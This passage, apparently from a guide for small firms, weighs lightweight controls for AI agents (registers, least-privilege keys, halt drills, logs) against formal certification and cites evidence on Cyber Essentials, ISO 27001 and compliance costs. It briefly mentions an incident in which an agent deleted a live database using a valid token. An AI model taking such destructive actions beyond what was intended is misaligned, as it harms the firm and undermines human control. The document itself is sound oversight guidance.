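| A key person's departure | Poor if only one person knows the set-up | Better, if the documents match the systems |
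| Proof to an outsider | The firm's own records | Stronger, especially if an independent auditor has tested the controls |

An enforced permission works fastest because the system refuses the request before it runs. At PocketOS, that would have saved the live database. Documents can help only before an incident, for example if preparing for an audit leads someone to find and replace an overly broad token.

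Both approaches go out of date when the agent changes. If a supplier adds a new tool to the agent on a random day, the next monthly review is about 15 days away on average, and the next annual audit about six months away. Certificates for individual security products have a similar weakness. *sec-certs* (2023) points out that such a certificate is valid only for a fixed configuration, and that people have found critical flaws in products certified to high levels of assurance. An office agent's configuration may not stay fixed for long, since its supplier can replace the model overnight.

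Lightweight controls are most likely to fail when someone leaves. If only the office manager knows that the invoice agent has a second key, the firm loses that knowledge when the manager leaves. Detailed formal documentation won't help much either if nobody else can log in to the bank's administration page. A firm can deal with both problems by writing a page of shutdown instructions and having a deputy practise them.

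Outsiders are harder to satisfy. *No Silver Bullet* (Asadi, Biering and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people at 15 small and medium-sized Danish companies that develop software, about half of which had fewer than ten employees. The interviewees used five main methods to show customers that their companies were secure: certifications, reports, questionnaires, interactive sessions and social proof (roughly, reputation). No method suited every case, and earlier research had found certification too costly and complicated for many small firms. An interactive session for an agent could be a video call in which the office manager halts the agent while the customer watches the log.

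### The best case for each

Lightweight controls act directly on the agent. When the firm revokes the invoice agent's key and blocks its account, the accounts system refuses the next request. A written policy requiring staff to revoke keys within 24 hours leaves the key working until somebody revokes it.

Research on ransomware shows a similar gap between having a control and being able to use it. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, one industry study found that organisations with backups were about as likely to pay a ransom as those without. Organisations that could recover their data paid in 65% of incidents, compared with 84% for those that couldn't. Asking a firm whether it keeps backups therefore does little to establish whether it could recover its data.

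The case for documentation starts with the weaknesses of undocumented practice, which depends on one person's memory and omits whatever that person never thought of. A standard's list of controls makes someone consider, for example, what happens to the agent's logs when the firm changes supplier. Some firms interviewed for DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for Britain's science and technology department, said getting certified had shown them weaknesses they hadn't noticed. An undocumented practice also can't satisfy a regulator, a customer or a court. If a supplier sues over a diverted payment, a dated record of the check is much stronger evidence than a claim that the firm always checks.

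A firm needs formal documentation only when it has to convince outsiders. It can write down what only one person knows in a few pages of instructions, and it can use a published checklist without paying for an audit. If nobody is asking the firm for proof, lightweight controls with good records are the better starting point.

### Sixteen hours in the first year

The following costs are illustrative. Suppose the twelve-person kitchen-fittings firm introduces three agents in a year, first an invoice agent, then one that emails customers about their orders, and then one that updates stock records. The office manager owns the invoice agent, the sales manager owns the email agent, and the warehouse manager owns the stock agent. The director is deputy for the invoice agent, and the office manager is deputy for the other two.

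| When | Task | Who | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, April and July | Set up the controls for one new agent | Its owner, with the deputy for the last half hour | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Last week of every month | Review all the agents in use | Office manager, who asks the other owners about changes | 12 × ½ = 6 |
| January, April, July and October | Halt drill: each new agent before it goes live, then the invoice agent again | The deputy halts, the owner keeps time | 4 × 1 = 4 |
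| **Total** | | | **16** |

The two hours of setup include half an hour for the charter and the register entry, an hour for the agent's accounts, credentials and permissions, and half an hour for writing the shutdown steps and going through them with the deputy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a blog post republished by New Business, advises organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

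A monthly review allows ten minutes per agent once all three are running. The office manager compares the register with the accounts that have signed in, looks for new tools or permissions, and checks the dates on the credentials. In the early months, the office manager can use the spare time to search for unregistered agents. A drill takes two people half an hour each, plus a check of the log once the agent's tokens should have expired.

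The setup estimate looks plausible because the two founders on Indie Hackers spent about a day and a half on their changes to five agents, or roughly two and a half hours per agent. In the second year, the firm would need only 10 hours if it added no agents.

However, the 16 hours leave out some work. Checking the invoice agent's output for an hour a week adds about 50 hours a year. If the three agents have six permanent keys between them, replacing each key twice a year at 15 minutes a time adds another three hours. The total also excludes building and testing the agents. Koch and Wellbrock suggest a 90-day plan for the first one.

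The European Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems provide a rough comparison, at the same €35 an hour:

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight controls for three agents | 16 | €560 |
| The same, with weekly checks of the invoice agent and manual key changes | 69 | About €2,400 |
| A user's oversight of one high-risk system for a year | About 140 to 230 | €5,000 to €8,000 |
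| A supplier's compliance and verification for an average high-risk system | Not given | €9,000 to €14,500 |

Comparing €560 with €5,000 exaggerates the difference, because the Commission's figure for users includes supervision time. When weekly checks are included, formal oversight costs about two to three times as much as the lightweight controls. The Commission's figure also covers one system with serious consequences for people, whereas the firm's covers three ordinary office agents. Even if every task in the calendar took twice as long, the lightweight controls would take 32 hours, less than one person's working week.

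### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The most quoted evidence that basic controls reduce harm comes from Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme. At the basic level, a firm completes a self-assessment and a certification body verifies its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Certificates last a year.

DSIT cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)'s *Cyber Essentials brochure* puts the reduction at 92%. The UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* presents the same figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

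The 80% figure falls short of proof because some of it may reflect the kind of firm that applies. Firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms probably do so more often. DSIT surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. The holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others, and thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls even without certification.

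The claims data also can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the paperwork, because certified firms have both. A fair test of the certificate would compare certified firms with uncertified firms that run the same five controls. The percentages are hard to apply to a single firm without the underlying claim rates. If 1 in 100 uncertified firms claimed each year, an 80% reduction would lower that to 1 in 500, and a 92% reduction to 1 in 1,250.

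The evidence is even less direct for agents. According to the NCSC brochure, the scheme's designers had in mind an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. They stopped at five controls partly because each extra one would have made the scheme harder and more expensive. An agent that deletes a database with a valid token is a different problem, and the closest of the five controls is the one on user access.

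*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 45 breaches from a security company's incident reports and marked where a control could have stopped each attack. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone could have stopped 25 of the 45 at the earliest stage. Most of the others also needed measures outside the scheme. Across all 45 incidents, logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 and staff education in 23, and backups would have helped with recovery in the nine ransomware cases.

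These judgements were made with hindsight and assume that each control would have worked properly. The sample also contains only successful attacks. But the results suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on prevention alone, which supports keeping logs and separate backups for agents as well.

### Other studies of security controls

DSIT also cites a 2015 study in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* explains why that result overstates real protection. In the 2015 study, researchers invented four companies and sampled 200 known software flaws, of which 137 could have affected those companies. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137, on the assumption that the companies installed updates promptly. In practice, companies often don't, and attackers pick the flaws that work best for them.

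The review's 18 studies used data from real organisations. In one insurance study, organisations that "hardened" their systems, for instance by switching off features they didn't need, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Managing privileged access, the measure closest to restricting an agent's credentials and permissions, had the second-largest effect, at 2.92. Two-step sign-in had the smallest effect, at 1.44, even though a Microsoft study found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Uneven use across an organisation is one possible explanation. The review concludes that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, which is a reason to be wary of yes-or-no questionnaires.

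An IBM study relevant to halt drills linked 26 factors to the cost of a data breach. Having and testing an incident response plan was associated with the third-largest saving. However, most research of this kind shows only correlations, and much of it comes from insurers and security companies.

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to establish whether security controls cause a change in incidents. They analysed 993 Israeli firms that knew of a government security directive, using an official survey from 2020 and 2021. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, probably because many had added controls after an attack or were attractive targets. To get around this, the researchers used full implementation of the 2017 directive to isolate differences in security that came before the incidents.

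The result reversed, and more controls now meant fewer incidents. Adopting six basic precautions, including strong passwords, prompt updates and encryption, reduced the estimated yearly chance of an incident at the riskiest large firms from 80% to 42%.

That is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the method has a weak point. Firms that had fully implemented the directive had only about one more control on average (15.8 compared with 14.7 out of 20). If they were also more careful in ways the survey didn't measure, the estimated effect of the controls would include the benefits of that care. The survey also covered only businesses with more than ten employees and counted only malicious incidents, including failed attacks, so an agent's honest mistake wouldn't have been counted.

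### Certificates and compliance without security

Evidence on certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is mixed. According to NTNU, a Norwegian university, an analysis of the country's electricity grid operators predicted that certification would significantly improve technical security at small operators. Results were inconclusive for medium-sized operators and negative for large ones. Small operators may gain more because they start with fewer formal routines. This is the best evidence here for giving a small organisation a formal system, but grid operators have engineers and regulators that a small business such as a kitchen-fittings firm lacks.

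Certified organisations can also have gaps in basic security. Of the 53 organisations DSIT found with ISO/IEC 27001 certification but no Cyber Essentials certificate, 42% (about 22) said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The percentage is imprecise because the sample is small and the answers are self-reported.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) examined compliance for appearances more directly, using data on over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. It distinguished hospitals that build IT practices into their daily work ("substantive" adopters) from those that adopt them mainly to look legitimate ("symbolic" adopters). Over time, security spending reduced breaches only among the substantive adopters. Smaller hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters.

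The researchers couldn't observe symbolic adoption directly, so they inferred it from hospitals' characteristics and changes in their breach risk over time. This means the breaches helped define the groups as well as test them. The data is also old. But the finding fits a familiar temptation for small firms to buy template policies the week before a customer's deadline.

Formal standards don't guarantee compliance either. Park and Hastings (2025) report in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied with the payment card industry's security standard in 2022, although earlier research had found that it can reduce card fraud. They suspect that weak enforcement is to blame, because the standard's penalties are far smaller than those under EU data protection law.

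This research supports putting working controls first. It doesn't show that paperwork is useless, and the Norwegian result suggests that paperwork may help small organisations in particular.

### One record for two purposes

A firm can avoid much of the extra cost of documentation by keeping its working records in a form that an auditor could use:

| Record | Everyday use | What it can show an auditor |
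|---|---|---|
| Agent register | Finding out whom to call | An inventory of AI systems with assigned roles |
| Access logs and permission reviews | Spotting misuse and surplus access | Monitoring and least privilege |
| Credential creation, rotation and revocation dates | Finding old keys | Removal of access that people or agents no longer need |
| Halt drill results | Knowing whether the shutdown steps work | Tested incident response and human oversight |

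*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), which scores AI-written programs against SOC 2, links the criterion on monitoring for anomalies and security events to access logs for stored files and audit logs of sign-ins. The office manager reads the same kinds of log in a monthly review.

The study also shows that a control can work without appearing in the evidence. In one task, programs that upload files to Amazon's cloud storage explicitly met 7 of 15 requirements. But Amazon now encrypts new storage and blocks public access by default, so the files had two further protections that the programs did not set. A firm that relies on a supplier's default setting should save a dated copy of the settings page as evidence and to help it notice if the default changes.

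A useful record names the person, the date, the system and the result. The entry for an invoice agent drill might read: "14 January. Director halted the agent using the written steps. Began 10:02, last action 10:06. Bank login failed because the password had expired. Reset on 15 January, second test passed." Including the failure makes the entry more credible and shows the firm what to fix, neither of which "Drill completed successfully" would do.

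The office manager can export the relevant logs at each monthly review and store them where the agent can't change them. Customers should get a copy with secrets and personal data removed. When a customer asked the founders on Indie Hackers what they had changed, they sent their write-up and the customer liked it, though a large company's purchasing department may be harder to please.

### When a small firm needs the formal layer

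Any one of four conditions is a good reason to add formal documentation.

A firm whose agent ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit should prepare to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems if the Act applies to it. Even where no law requires documentation, a rejected applicant may ask how the firm reached its decision.

An agent that reads patients' records, card numbers or large amounts of other personal data is subject to the rules that already apply to that data. The firm should find out what records those rules require it to keep before it connects the agent, because shutting the agent down can't undo a disclosure.

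If several large customers ask a supplier similar security questions, one certificate that they all accept may cost less than answering each of them. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* describes how small suppliers with several large clients spend a lot of time on separate security questionnaires. It also cites St. James's Place, a wealth manager that began requiring Cyber Essentials Plus in 2023. Among the certificate holders that DSIT surveyed, a third of contracts over the previous year had required Cyber Essentials, and 76% said that certification reduced the checks customers made on them.

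**Many agents.** At ten minutes per agent, monthly reviews of 20 agents would take 40 hours a year. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the review time. Three agents form 3 pairs that could pass data or instructions to each other, while 20 form 190. Nobody can keep track of 190 pairs from memory, so the firm needs written rules for approving new agents, a regular risk assessment and someone other than the owners to check the records. No threshold has been tested, but ten agents, which form 45 pairs, would be a sensible point to introduce these controls.

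A firm that meets one of these conditions should still get the controls working before it writes the policies. If a customer wants a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the firm should start keeping dated records before the audit period begins.
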